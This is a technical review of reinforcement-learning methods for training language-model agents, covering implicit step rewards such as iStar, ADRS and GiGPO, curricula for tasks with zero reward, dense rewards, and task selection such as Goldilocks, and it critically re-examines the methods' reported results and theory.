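Estimating $Z(x)$ takes a great deal of computation because it is a sum over all possible responses. But the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put $\beta \log(\pi_\varphi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ directly into the Bradley–Terry loss, where $\pi_\varphi$ is the model in training. This expression, the model's implicit reward, is positive for a response that training has made more likely than it was under the reference model.

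The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the implicit reward is a sum with one term per token. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) uses these terms as a process reward model (PRM) that needs only outcome labels. Also training the PRM on the step labels of *Math-Shepherd* brought no further improvement.

Training only ever judges the total, so it isn't obvious that a single term means anything. In an ideal case it does. Suppose the model perfectly fits a reward $R$ for whole rollouts, and each action fully determines the next state. Then the formula for $\pi^*$ implies

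$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid s\big],$$

where the average runs over the reference model's continuations from $s$. If $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $V$ rises with the reference model's chance of success, so a step earns reward by improving that chance. With $\beta = 1$, a step that raises it from 30% to 50% earns 0.20, about the same as the progress reward of Setlur and colleagues. With $\beta = 0.05$, it earns 0.026, and so does a step that raises it from 3% to 5%, because a small $\beta$ rewards relative improvement. The reference model plays the part of the prover, but nobody has to sample continuations from it.

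PRIME, proposed by Cui et al. (2025) in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, trains a policy on these token terms. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME updates the implicit PRM on each batch of rollouts using their outcomes, then sums the token rewards into returns, combines them with the outcome reward, and subtracts the average of the other attempts. Sampling continuations for step labels would take about ten times as many rollouts, according to the PRIME paper. PRIME improved on its starting model by an average of 15.1% across several reasoning benchmarks, but that figure includes any contribution from the outcome reward.

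### GiGPO compares actions taken in the same state

GiGPO assigns credit to steps without a learned reward. According to *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), it finds anchor states, which are states that occur in several rollouts of the same task, such as the same page of search results, and compares the actions the agent took in them. *STAPO* (2026), which builds on GiGPO, describes this comparison as using the return-to-go.

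Suppose three attempts reach the same results page, with $\gamma = 0.95$. The first opens the right kettle and buys it two steps later, for a return-to-go of 0.90. The second opens the wrong item, comes back, and buys the right kettle four steps later, for 0.81. The third goes to the next page and fails, for 0. Subtracting the mean gives step advantages of +0.33, +0.24 and −0.57. GiGPO adds them to the usual group advantage, with a weight $\omega$, as *State2State* (2026) writes it:

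$$A(a_t) = A^E(\tau) + \omega A^S(a_t).$$

Here $A^E$ is the advantage of the whole rollout $\tau$ and $A^S$ is the advantage of the step. The step advantages come from real outcomes, so there is no reward model to exploit. But they are zero if every attempt fails, and they require the same state to recur, which almost never happens in a free conversation. *STAPO* relaxes this requirement by grouping free-text states that are similar, even if they are not identical.

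### How iStar trains its step rewards

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, keep GiGPO's sum but take the step advantages from an implicit PRM. Their method, iStar, first appeared in September 2025. A step is a whole turn, including the agent's reasoning and its command. With GRPO as the underlying algorithm, each iteration works as follows:

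1. The current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ makes eight rollouts of each task, and a checker or judge scores the outcomes.
2. The implicit PRM $\pi_\varphi$, as the previous iteration left it, scores every step. With $h_t$ for the history up to step $t$, the reward is $$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\varphi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$
3. iStar normalizes the outcome rewards within the group to get $A^E$. It also normalizes the step rewards, using the mean and standard deviation of all steps in the group, to get $A^S$.
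4. The policy trains on $A = A^E + \alpha A^S$, usually with $\alpha = 1$.
5. The PRM trains on pairs of a good rollout $\tau^+$ and a bad one $\tau^-$, with the loss $$-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\varphi(\tau^+)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\varphi(\tau^-)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau^-)}\right).$$ The probability of a rollout here is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions, without the website's replies.
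6. The updated policy becomes the new $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Standard DPO would keep the original model as the reference throughout.

In this example a group has only two rollouts of three steps, one successful and one not, and $\beta = 0.05$.

| Step | $\pi_\varphi/\pi_{\text{old}}$ | Step reward | $A^E$ | $A^S$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success: search for kettles | 1.2 | 0.009 | +1 | +0.44 | +1.44 |
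| Success: look at toasters | 0.8 | −0.011 | +1 | −0.65 | +0.35 |
| Success: buy the right kettle | 1.5 | 0.020 | +1 | +1.04 | +2.04 |
| Failure: search for kettles | 1.2 | 0.009 | −1 | +0.44 | −0.56 |
| Failure: open the right kettle | 1.3 | 0.013 | −1 | +0.65 | −0.35 |
| Failure: buy the wrong color | 0.5 | −0.035 | −1 | −1.92 | −2.92 |

Plain GRPO would give the toaster detour the same +1 as the purchase. iStar gives the detour much less, and it assigns most of the penalty for the failure to the choice of the wrong color. The step rewards sum to 0.018 for the success and −0.012 for the failure, so the PRM gives only a 50.8% probability that the success is the better rollout. Training on the loss therefore continues to widen the gap between the two sums.

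Dividing by the standard deviation removes $\beta$ from $A^S$, so $\beta$ matters only through the PRM's training. The division also gives the step advantages the same spread whether or not the PRM has learned anything useful. In a group where every attempt fails, $A^E$ is zero but the step advantages remain, so the policy still learns from what the PRM learned on other tasks. But an agent that never succeeds would give the PRM no pairs to learn from. The untrained WebShop agent completes 21.5% of its purchases, and at that rate a group of eight attempts contains at least one success 86% of the time.

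Repeating a harmless step brings less reward here than under a fixed bonus. As the policy becomes more likely to take the step, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ rises and the reward falls, unless the PRM's probability for the step rises just as much.

### Shopping, puzzles and conversations

Liu and colleagues tested iStar on WebShop and on VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent sees a picture of a room and must push boxes onto targets. Some mistakes can't be undone, because a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with seven billion parameters, and iStar used RLOO for the outcome part. The table gives the mean and spread over three training runs.

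| Training | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 14.1% |
| RLOO | 77.4% ± 1.1 | 86.3% ± 0.6 |
| GRPO | 80.1% ± 1.7 | 85.6% ± 2.8 |
| PRIME | 81.5% ± 1.8 | – |
| GiGPO | 84.1% ± 3.9 | 85.9% ± 2.6 |
| iStar with RLOO | 86.5% ± 2.8 | 91.7% ± 1.2 |

iStar clearly improves on RLOO on both tasks. Its 2.4-point lead over GiGPO on WebShop is smaller than the spread of either method, so three runs aren't enough to establish it. Its 5.8-point lead over GiGPO on VisualSokoban is much more convincing. For every method, Liu and colleagues report each run's best validation score rather than its last, which makes all the figures somewhat too high, especially for methods whose scores fluctuate.

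In SOTOPIA, the third test, the agent talks to another language model and pursues a private goal, such as a good price in a negotiation. GPT-4o rates from 0 to 10 how well the agent achieved its goal, and a rollout counts as good for the PRM if it scores above 6. PRIME needs a binary outcome and GiGPO needs recurring states, so Liu and colleagues did not test either. On the hard scenarios, iStar raised the score of a Llama model trained with GRPO from 7.92 to 8.06 in conversations with itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 with GPT-4o as the partner. These gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points are relative gains of about 2% and 7%, though Liu and colleagues report them as 14% and 48%. A policy trained directly with DPO on pairs of rollouts scored only 6.68 in conversations with itself.

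The ablations use one training run each:

| Variant | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, outcome reward only | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| With the puzzle's own step rewards | – | 87.5% |
| Step rewards added to the outcome reward before computing advantages | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| A reward for each token instead of each step | 82.0% | 89.1% |
| Full iStar | 89.1% | 93.0% |

The single iStar run on WebShop is 2.6 points above the three-run average, so the gaps in that column are probably too large. The order is the same on both tasks, which supports scoring whole steps and normalizing them separately. Liu and colleagues argue that combining the advantages makes credit depend on final success and so prevents the agent from exploiting the step rewards. But the two advantages are added, so a step with $A^S = 1.5$ in a rollout with $A^E = -1$ still gets +0.5.

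WebShop success was 79.7% with the weight $\alpha$ set to 0.5, 89.1% at 1 and 78.1% at 2, so a poor choice of $\alpha$ loses most of the gain over RLOO. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model also lowered success, to 82.8%.

### Are the step rewards potential-based?

In a preprint version of the paper, Liu and colleagues call the method OPRL and describe the step rewards as "preference-consistent, potential-based shaping and bounded". In the version published at the ICLR conference, they claim only that the loss is equivalent to a Bradley–Terry model with a reward for each step. This weaker claim is correct, because the logarithm turns the product of action probabilities into a sum.

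The stronger claim is easy to satisfy in form. Each state contains its whole history, so we can define its potential as the sum of the step rewards so far, and with $\gamma = 1$ any step reward is then a difference of potentials. But the theorem also requires the potential to be zero at the end of the rollout. For iStar, the final potential is $\beta \log(\pi_\varphi(\tau)/\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau))$, which differs between rollouts because the PRM is trained to make it differ. If the PRM scores a certain style of rollout higher, the total reward favors that style too.

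In the ideal case above, this would do no harm. The step rewards would add up to $R - V(s_0)$, where $V(s_0)$ is the value of the initial state, so they would only give the outcome more weight. But the loss doesn't determine such an $R$. Every training pair ranks a success above a failure, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, and the scores therefore depend on how long the PRM has trained.

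The reference policy also changes during training, so the same action can earn different rewards. Suppose the PRM gives an action a probability of 0.6, and the policy's own probability for it rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and then to 0.8. With $\beta = 0.05$, the action earns +0.035, then 0, then −0.014, although the task has not changed. There is therefore no single reward function $R + F$ whose optimal policies could be compared with the original ones. The change does not affect the cancellation within a rollout, because all steps in a rollout use the same two models.

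iStar also doesn't use the cancellation. It credits each step with its own normalized reward, without the return-to-go, and policy invariance depends on adding up the later rewards. The exception for immediate bonuses applies if the potential is the current policy's own value function. In the ideal case, iStar comes close to this, and it does so because the reference changes: $V$ then describes the chance of success of the latest policy instead of the original one. So the feature that conflicts with a fixed potential may be one reason why the method works. This is a derivation under strong assumptions, and it makes iStar's safety depend on how well the PRM predicts success.

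Liu and colleagues don't check the step rewards against sampled continuations. The average step reward rises early in training, before the outcome reward, and they take this as a sign that the agent first learns good local actions. The average is a poor measure of local action quality because, for actions sampled from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the expected value of $\log(\pi_\varphi/\pi_{\text{old}})$ can never exceed zero, and it gets closer to zero as the two models' probabilities become more alike. The early rise was strongest on VisualSokoban, where the PRM starts from a different model than the policy. That PRM is text-only, so it presumably scores moves from the agent's written reasoning without seeing the board.

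### ADRS: the policy rescores its own words

iStar trains a second model to obtain its probabilities. ADRS, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* in August 2026, gets them by giving the policy more to read. The extra text is a "skill", a short guide to a type of task with subgoals, rules and common mistakes. The agent never sees it while acting, either in training or in use.

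1. The policy makes eight rollouts of a task without the skill.
2. A frozen copy of the same policy reads the skill and the history, and computes the log-probability of each token that the agent wrote.
3. ADRS subtracts the average within each step and divides by a standard deviation. The resulting scores add up to zero over the step.
4. A gate between 0 and 1 multiplies the scores. It is higher if rollouts that the frozen copy considers likely also tend to have higher returns.
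5. The scores of a rollout add up to zero, so they would vanish from GRPO's group comparison. ADRS therefore normalizes them across all tokens in the group to get $Z_t$, and trains on $A_t = A^{\text{traj}} + \eta Z_t$, where $A^{\text{traj}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage. The weight $\eta$ is 0.1 on ALFWorld and 0.02 on WebShop.

Suppose the agent wrote "open the steel kettle", and the words' log-probabilities with the skill are −0.1, −0.1, −1.0 and −0.4. Subtracting their average, −0.4, gives centered scores of +0.3, +0.3, −0.6 and 0. "Steel" gets the lowest score even if the skill raised its probability from 10% to 37%, because ADRS doesn't subtract the log-probability without the skill. The score therefore rewards predictable words, which are not always the ones the skill recommends.

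For the gate, each rollout gets a weight $c$ between 0 and 1 that increases with its average log-probability. ADRS compares the average return weighted by $c$ with the average weighted by $1-c$. Zhang and colleagues show that the difference is

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(c, R)}{\bar{c}\,(1-\bar{c})},$$

so its sign matches the covariance between confidence and return. With weights of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and returns of 1, 1, 0 and 0, $d$ is 0.4 and the gate is $\operatorname{sigmoid}(2 \times 0.4) = 0.69$. With the returns reversed it is 0.31, so unreliable scores count for less but still push in the same direction.

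In the GRPO version, however, the gate cancels out. All rollouts of a task share one gate value, and step 5 divides by the standard deviation of the gated scores within that group, so halving every score also halves the standard deviation and leaves $Z_t$ unchanged. The gate can have an effect with GiGPO, where it may differ between anchor states.

### Why a zero sum does not make the reward safe

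Scores that add up to zero look like potential-based shaping. In the example, assigning potentials of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0 and 0 to the positions before, between and after the four words reproduces the scores exactly. Zhang and colleagues point out that this match is only an algebraic identity, and that policy invariance would require a fixed potential that depends on the state alone.

In the example, the potential after "open the" is 0.6. If the third word had instead had a log-probability of −0.2, the average would have been −0.2, the first two scores +0.1 each, and the potential after "open the" 0.2. The potential therefore depends on words the agent has yet to write, even though the text so far is the same. The theorem requires the potential to be chosen in advance, which is impossible here.

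ADRS also credits each token only with its own score, so the zero sum gives no protection during training, though the small weight $\eta$ gives some. With one success among eight attempts, a token in a failed attempt has a GRPO advantage of −0.38, and at $\eta = 0.1$ its combined advantage becomes positive only if $Z_t$ is above 3.8. When all eight attempts have the same outcome, the token scores are the only reward signal.

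### What ADRS gained

Zhang and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 150 steps. SDAR, an earlier method, also uses skills during training but adds a separate loss for them.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.0% | 63.3% | 36.4% |
| SDAR | 84.4% | 68.0% | 43.4% |
| ADRS | 94.5% | 76.6% | 45.0% |

The 19.5-point gain on ALFWorld is relative to a GRPO success rate of 75.0%. In the paper's own run, GRPO reached 84.4%, which reduces the gain to 10.1 points. After 300 steps, the main ADRS system ended at 89.8%, another ADRS variant at 96.1%, and GRPO at 86.7%. Each figure comes from a test on 128 tasks, and the paper does not report how much results vary between training runs. On WebShop, two runs that the paper lists under the same ADRS variant ended at 78.9% and 84.4%.

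ADRS may not help at all on search questions, which allow only four tool calls. The scores Zhang and colleagues list for it on the seven datasets average 44.1%, below the 44.6% for GRPO with a simple distillation loss. In a direct comparison with their own GRPO run, ADRS scored 38.3% and GRPO 38.4%. On ALFWorld, ADRS reached 78.1% when trained on 60% of the tasks, which is above the 75.0% for GRPO with all the tasks but below the 84.4%.

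With GiGPO as the underlying algorithm, success on ALFWorld at step 150 was 82.8% without ADRS, 87.5% with the centered scores and 89.8% with the gate added. Over the last three checkpoints of 300-step runs, success averaged 93.0%, 91.9% and 94.3%, in the same order. The centered scores seem to speed up learning without raising the final success rate, and the gate's gain of about 2 points could be due to chance.

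None of these ablations removes the skill text. A frozen copy given only the history would also favor predictable words, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from the skill text. Zhang and colleagues also compared log-probabilities with and without the skill in four successful ALFWorld rollouts. At step 150, the skill raised the log-probability of object words by 0.46 on average and lowered that of action words by 0.86. They interpret these large differences as evidence that the signal concentrates on the words that matter, but the skill made the action words less likely even though those actions had led to success.

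## Choosing tasks and preference data to make rewards informative

iStar cannot help an agent that never succeeds. Data-centric methods leave the form of the reward alone and change the training data. Some choose different tasks, so that the plain outcome reward separates good attempts from bad ones. Others choose the preference pairs from which a reward model learns.

### When no attempt succeeds

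Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a puzzle it could not solve even by chance. The model reads a list of connections in a star-shaped graph, where several paths run outward from a center. It can reason in writing before it answers with the path from the center to a given endpoint. The reward is 1 for the exact path and 0 otherwise.

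The number and length of the paths determine the difficulty. On graphs with three paths of three nodes (3×3), the untrained model succeeded about 20% of the time. On 10×10 graphs it never succeeded, and four training methods left its success rate at zero.

| Method | What it adds | Result on 10×10 graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Nothing; it is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation | Every attempt scores 0, so there is no gradient |
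| VinePPO | Credit for each step's change in the policy's own success rate, estimated from three continuations | Every continuation fails, so every change is 0 |
| Progress rewards | The same kind of credit, but with the success rate of a prover | The prover, which takes the best of four attempts by the untrained model, fails too |
| Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning | An objective that needs only one success in eight attempts, to encourage variety | There is no success to reinforce |

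All four methods learned the 3×3 task, so faulty code is an unlikely explanation. VinePPO and progress rewards give every step a reward, but they compute it from the difference between two success rates, so the reward is zero when both rates are zero.

Prakash and Buvanesh then tried two stronger provers. The first, trained on 5×5 graphs, solved about 65% of the 10×10 graphs, and the second, trained on both sizes, solved about 85%. About half of all steps now earned a non-zero reward with the first prover and 60% with the second, but the learner still never solved the task. It often repeated one character or word until it reached the length limit. The researchers suspect that the provers were too different from the learner.

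The provers may also have been too strong, a problem Setlur and colleagues had already described. Both provers took the best of four attempts. With a 65% success rate per attempt, at least one of the four succeeds 98.5% of the time if the attempts are independent. At the start of the puzzle, a good step can then earn at most 1.5 percentage points more than a harmless repetition. The experiments did not include a prover of intermediate strength.

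Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning failed in a different way. With eight attempts, its formula gives failures a weight between 7 and 8 at any failure rate. If every attempt fails, each update pushes the model away from what it has just written, and the model has no successful attempt to learn from. The output degenerated even on 5×5 graphs, which Dr. GRPO can learn. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model kept training stable, but the success rate stayed at zero.

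What worked was to add easier graphs and train with ordinary Dr. GRPO.

| Training graphs, in equal parts | Success on new 10×10 graphs |
|---|---|
| 10×10 | 0% |
| 5×5 | About 65% |
| 10×10 and 5×5 | About 85% |
| 10×10 and 2×5 (two paths of five nodes) | Not learned |
| 10×10 and 5×2 (five paths of two nodes) | Not learned |
| All four sizes | Learned |

The second row shows that most of the gain came from transfer, because that model never trained on a 10×10 graph. On 5×5 graphs, the model can learn to follow a path to its end, go back and try the next one, a strategy that also works with ten paths.

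From the very easy graphs, the model learned habits that do not transfer to the hard ones. With 2×5 graphs, it learned to check two paths and then answer. With 5×2 graphs, it looked up the endpoint in the list and never needed to backtrack. In both cases the average training reward leveled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half.

Prakash and Buvanesh recommend mixing in tasks of every available difficulty, since developers rarely know in advance which difficulty will transfer. Their evidence comes from one model and one puzzle. The puzzle needs almost no outside knowledge, and its difficulty depends on two numbers. It is much less obvious how to make a particular software bug easier to fix while still teaching the same skill. The method also requires the model to succeed sometimes on the easier tasks.

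### Dense rewards for rare behavior

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They argue that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach a model behavior it almost never produces.

Their first task is to write an exact film quote of 68 characters. The sparse reward requires the whole quote. The dense reward uses the edit distance $D$, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the output into the quote:

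$$r = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{D}{n}\right),$$

where $n$ is the length of the longer text.

The second task is a single problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with the answer 117. A language model with 32 billion parameters checks each solution for five milestones worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The right answer earns 1, while an answer of 118, which comes from counting one solution twice, earns 0.6. A solution loses 0.3 for going in circles. This reward scores only finished solutions, although Clay and colleagues call it an idealized process reward model. Both dense rewards therefore make feedback less sparse but no less delayed.

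| Model and task | Before training | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, quote | 3.52% | 99.9% | Over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quote | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quote | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, quote | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME problem | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| The same model after training against the correct answer | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

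The two studies agree that no model that started at 0.00% improved with either reward. The large gains came from models that already succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of attempts, which is rare but enough to reinforce once the dense reward has made success more common. A measured 0.00% doesn't prove that success is impossible. The true rate could still be 0.03% with the 10,000 samples used for the quote, and about 2% with the 128 samples used for the AIME problem.

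The studies also differ in the source of their dense signal. VinePPO and progress rewards need some attempts to succeed, whereas edit distance and milestones compare a failed output with a known answer and can rank two failures. The graph puzzle also has a known answer, so one could reward the share of correct nodes in the path, but Prakash and Buvanesh did not test this. Their results therefore don't show that every dense reward fails when success starts at zero, nor do the results of Clay and colleagues show that one works there.

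A reward that ranks failures must rank them in an order that leads to the goal. A text can share many letters with the quote without being a step towards it, which may be why Qwen3-8B learned nothing. Edit distance also gives a weak signal near the goal, because a quote with one wrong letter already earns $1 - 1/68$, or 0.985, and correcting it adds almost nothing. Clay and colleagues give a similar explanation for why models that had first learned the quote produced exact copies less often with the dense reward than with the sparse one.

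On the AIME problem, the model that had trained against the correct answer raised its average reward to about 0.6 without ever answering 117. The researchers take this as a sign that it was relearning the intermediate steps. But 0.6 is the most a solution can earn without the right answer, so the model may have stopped improving once it earned all the partial credit.

The 92.2% result shows how much an accurate signal can help. However, the researchers already knew the solution to this one problem when they wrote its milestones, and they tested the model on the same problem. Writing equally good milestones for thousands of tasks would be harder.

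### Why a success rate near one half helps most

The easier graphs worked because some attempts succeeded and others failed. A binary reward $r$ with success probability $p$ has mean $p$. Since $r^2 = r$, the mean of $r^2$ is also $p$, and the variance is

$$p - p^2 = p(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{4} - \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

The last form shows that the variance is largest at $p = 1/2$, where it is 0.25. At a success rate of 1%, it is 0.0099.

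Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, derive how this affects GRPO. Let $g_1$ be the average direction that makes a successful attempt more likely, and $g_0$ the same for a failed attempt. A success has probability $p$ and advantage $(1-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A failure has probability $1-p$ and advantage $-p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In both cases the probability times the advantage has size $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the expected gradient is

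$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(g_1 - g_0).$$

Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so its factor is $p(1-p)$. At a success rate of 1%, the GRPO factor is 20% of its maximum and the Dr. GRPO factor only 4%. Groups without a gradient are also least likely at a success rate of one half.

The difference $g_1 - g_0$ varies between questions too, so a question that the policy solves half the time isn't always the most useful one. Mahrooghi and colleagues present the formula as a simplified motivation for their method, Goldilocks, which works as follows:

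1. Draw eight questions at random from the training set.
2. Let a second, small language model, the selector, read each question and predict the standard deviation of the rewards that the policy's attempts would get.
3. With probability 0.8, take the question with the highest prediction. Otherwise take one of the eight at random, so that the selector also learns about questions it underrates.
4. Let the policy make 16 attempts at the question, and train it with GRPO.
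5. Train the selector on the observed value $\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of successful attempts, using the latest 128 questions.

DAPO discards groups of responses that all receive the same reward after generating them, whereas Goldilocks is designed to avoid generating such groups. Goldilocks's selector can also evaluate questions that the policy has never attempted.

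An earlier method, prompt curriculum learning (PCL), predicts the success rate and picks questions near 0.5. This can select uninformative questions if the selector cannot tell some questions apart. Suppose the policy always solves half of these questions and never solves the other half. The selector predicts a success rate of 0.5 for each, but all attempts in a group get the same reward. In general, if the success rates of questions the selector cannot tell apart have mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, the average reward variance per question is $\mu(1-\mu) - \tau^2$, which here is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. A selector that predicts the spread of the rewards directly would learn to avoid these questions.

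The main test used OpenMathReasoning, a set of over three million problems. The last column shows how many fewer training steps Goldilocks needed to reach GRPO's final accuracy.

| Policy | GRPO | PCL | Goldilocks | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 16.0% | 14.5% | 20.0% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 37.5% | 44.6% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.0% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 42% |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 40.1% | 38.4% | 44.3% | 49% |
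| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 50.6% | 52.6% | 49% |

The comparison between GRPO and Goldilocks is fairer than most because the Goldilocks selector takes up one of the eight processors, which leaves the policy with an eighth less data per step. Over four training runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 40.3% and Goldilocks 44.5%, with spreads of 0.6 and 0.3 points.

On Polaris, a set of about 50,000 questions, the gains over GRPO ranged from 0.3 to 4.5 points. The largest model scored highest with MoPPS, which tracks the policy's record on each question (38.9%, compared with about 36% for Goldilocks). Predicting from the text seems most useful when the policy rarely sees the same question twice. All these tests used mathematics questions and policies with at most seven billion parameters.

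Goldilocks cannot make an unsolvable question solvable. It postpones the question until training on others has brought it within reach.

### Starting an agent close to the goal

One way to make a task easier for an agent is to complete most of the steps in advance. In an online shopping task, for example, the right kettle could already be in the cart, so the agent only has to check out. A reverse curriculum starts the agent near the end of the task, then moves the starting point earlier as the agent improves.

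An agent that makes 20 two-way choices at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it starts three choices before the end, it succeeds once in eight attempts. When it has mastered those three choices, it can start six before the end and again has to guess only three correctly. Seven such stages cover the whole task, and each needs about eight attempts for a first success.

In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this to the household tasks in ALFWorld and the shopping tasks in WebShop. They start the agent near the end of a recorded successful attempt at each training task. When the agent succeeds often enough from there (60% of the time on ALFWorld and 78% on WebShop), they move the start three steps earlier.

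As the start moves back, one final reward again has to cover more and more actions. The method therefore splits each attempt in two. From the current start, the policy makes eight short beginnings, five steps long in the reverse stage. Beginnings with identical actions count as reaching the same endpoint. The policy then continues twice from each distinct endpoint $e$, and the share of successful continuations is the endpoint's estimated value $\hat{V}(e)$. The beginning and the continuation get separate advantages:

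$$A^L(e) = \hat{V}(e) - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{e'} m(e')\,\hat{V}(e'), \qquad A^R(e,j) = R_{e,j} - R_{e,\text{other}}.$$

Here $m(e')$ is the number of beginnings that reached $e'$, $R_{e,j}$ is the outcome of continuation $j$, and $R_{e,\text{other}}$ is the outcome of the other continuation from the same endpoint. In the following example, the average value is (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0)/8 = 0.625.

| Endpoint | Beginnings that reach it | Outcomes | Advantage of the beginning | Advantages of the continuations |
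|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right kettle's page | 4 | 1 and 1 | +0.375 | 0 and 0 |
| Page of search results | 2 | 1 and 0 | −0.125 | +1 and −1 |
| Page about toasters | 2 | 0 and 0 | −0.625 | 0 and 0 |

The agent learns how to reach the kettle's page and, separately, how to finish from the search results. Both signals come from real outcomes, as in GiGPO. But with two continuations, the estimated value can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so it is rough.

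Training along recorded attempts also makes the policy's behavior less varied. On WebShop, the number of distinct endpoints per group fell from 4.08 to 2.21 during the reverse stage. A second, forward stage therefore starts from the actual beginning of the task and gradually lengthens the first part, so the agent reaches states that are not in the recordings. The number of endpoints then rose to 6.68 and later settled at 4.92.

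| Training of the 1.5B model | Success on WebShop |
|---|---|
| Reverse stage only | 68.8% |
| Reverse and forward stages | 74.7% |
| With paired advantages in the reverse stage | 76.6% |
| With paired advantages in both stages | 80.2% |

Du and colleagues compare the last figure with 56.8% for GRPO and 65.0% for GiGPO, both taken from earlier papers. On these numbers, the choice of starting points accounts for most of the gain over GRPO. The differences between neighboring rows are less certain, because the reported spread for the method comes from three evaluations of one trained model, not from separate training runs.

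The new method's lead over GiGPO also depends on which GiGPO results are used. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the new method reached 82.6% on WebShop and 96.1% on ALFWorld, compared with the paper's figures of 72.8% and 90.8% for GiGPO. But with models of the same size, GiGPO reached 84.1% on WebShop in the iStar experiments and 98.1% on ALFWorld in the DARS experiments.

The method requires a successful recording of each training task and a way to restart from the middle of it. Restarting this way is possible in a simulated shop but usually not in a live one. If every continuation fails, both advantages are zero and the agent again has no signal.

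### A different mix of tasks is a different objective

Choosing tasks doesn't change the reward for any task, so it can't create a loop like the one with the kettle and the cart. But training maximizes the average reward over the chosen tasks, so a different mix can favor a different policy.

Suppose 90% of customers order a single item and 10% order a bundle. Developers find that single-item orders have become too easy for the agent, so they train it on equal numbers of both.

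| Policy | Single items | Bundles | Average for customers | Average in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| B | 85% | 60% | 82.5% | 72.5% |

Training favors policy B, although customers are better off with A. A policy that handled both kinds of order well would avoid this conflict, but a small model may have to do worse on one kind to do better on the other.

Developers can detect this by testing on the original mix. Mahrooghi and colleagues test on 5,000 problems drawn at random from each dataset. The training reward can't replace this test, because a selector that keeps choosing questions the policy solves about half the time can hold the reward near 0.5 while the policy improves.

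The choice of tasks also affects how widely a bad reward harms a model's abilities. Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3, an open language model, on random rewards. With 100 mathematics prompts, accuracy fell from 86% to about 32% on grade-school mathematics, but only from about 65% to 62% on a test of general knowledge. With 10,000 mixed prompts, performance collapsed on mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. The smaller set was also more repetitive, so the damage may have been narrower because of the subject, the repetition or both.

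### Choosing pairs for a reward model

Many tasks have no automatic checker, so their reward comes from a model trained on preference pairs. These pairs determine which differences between responses the model can detect. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the standard Bradley–Terry loss, without margins, and focused on selecting the pairs, keeping 26 million of the 40 million they gathered from public sources.

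The first stage had eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. People carefully checked a small set, using search engines and running code where necessary. Language models labeled a larger set, with similar human-checked pairs as examples. In each round, the researchers tested the current reward model on the human-checked pairs and looked for new pairs like those it had trouble with. If the model gave the correct preference a probability $p$, the number of similar pairs to fetch was

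$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5, \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

The rule thus added eight similar pairs for each pair the model got wrong, four for a pair at 60%, and only one for a pair at 95%. Like Goldilocks, it focuses on examples where the model is still unsure, but it also includes confident mistakes.

In the second stage, the best reward model so far and another trained only on human-checked pairs guided the selection of the remaining millions of pairs, without human involvement. If the best model confidently agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair was kept without relabeling. This saves much work but could preserve errors that the model shares with the label.

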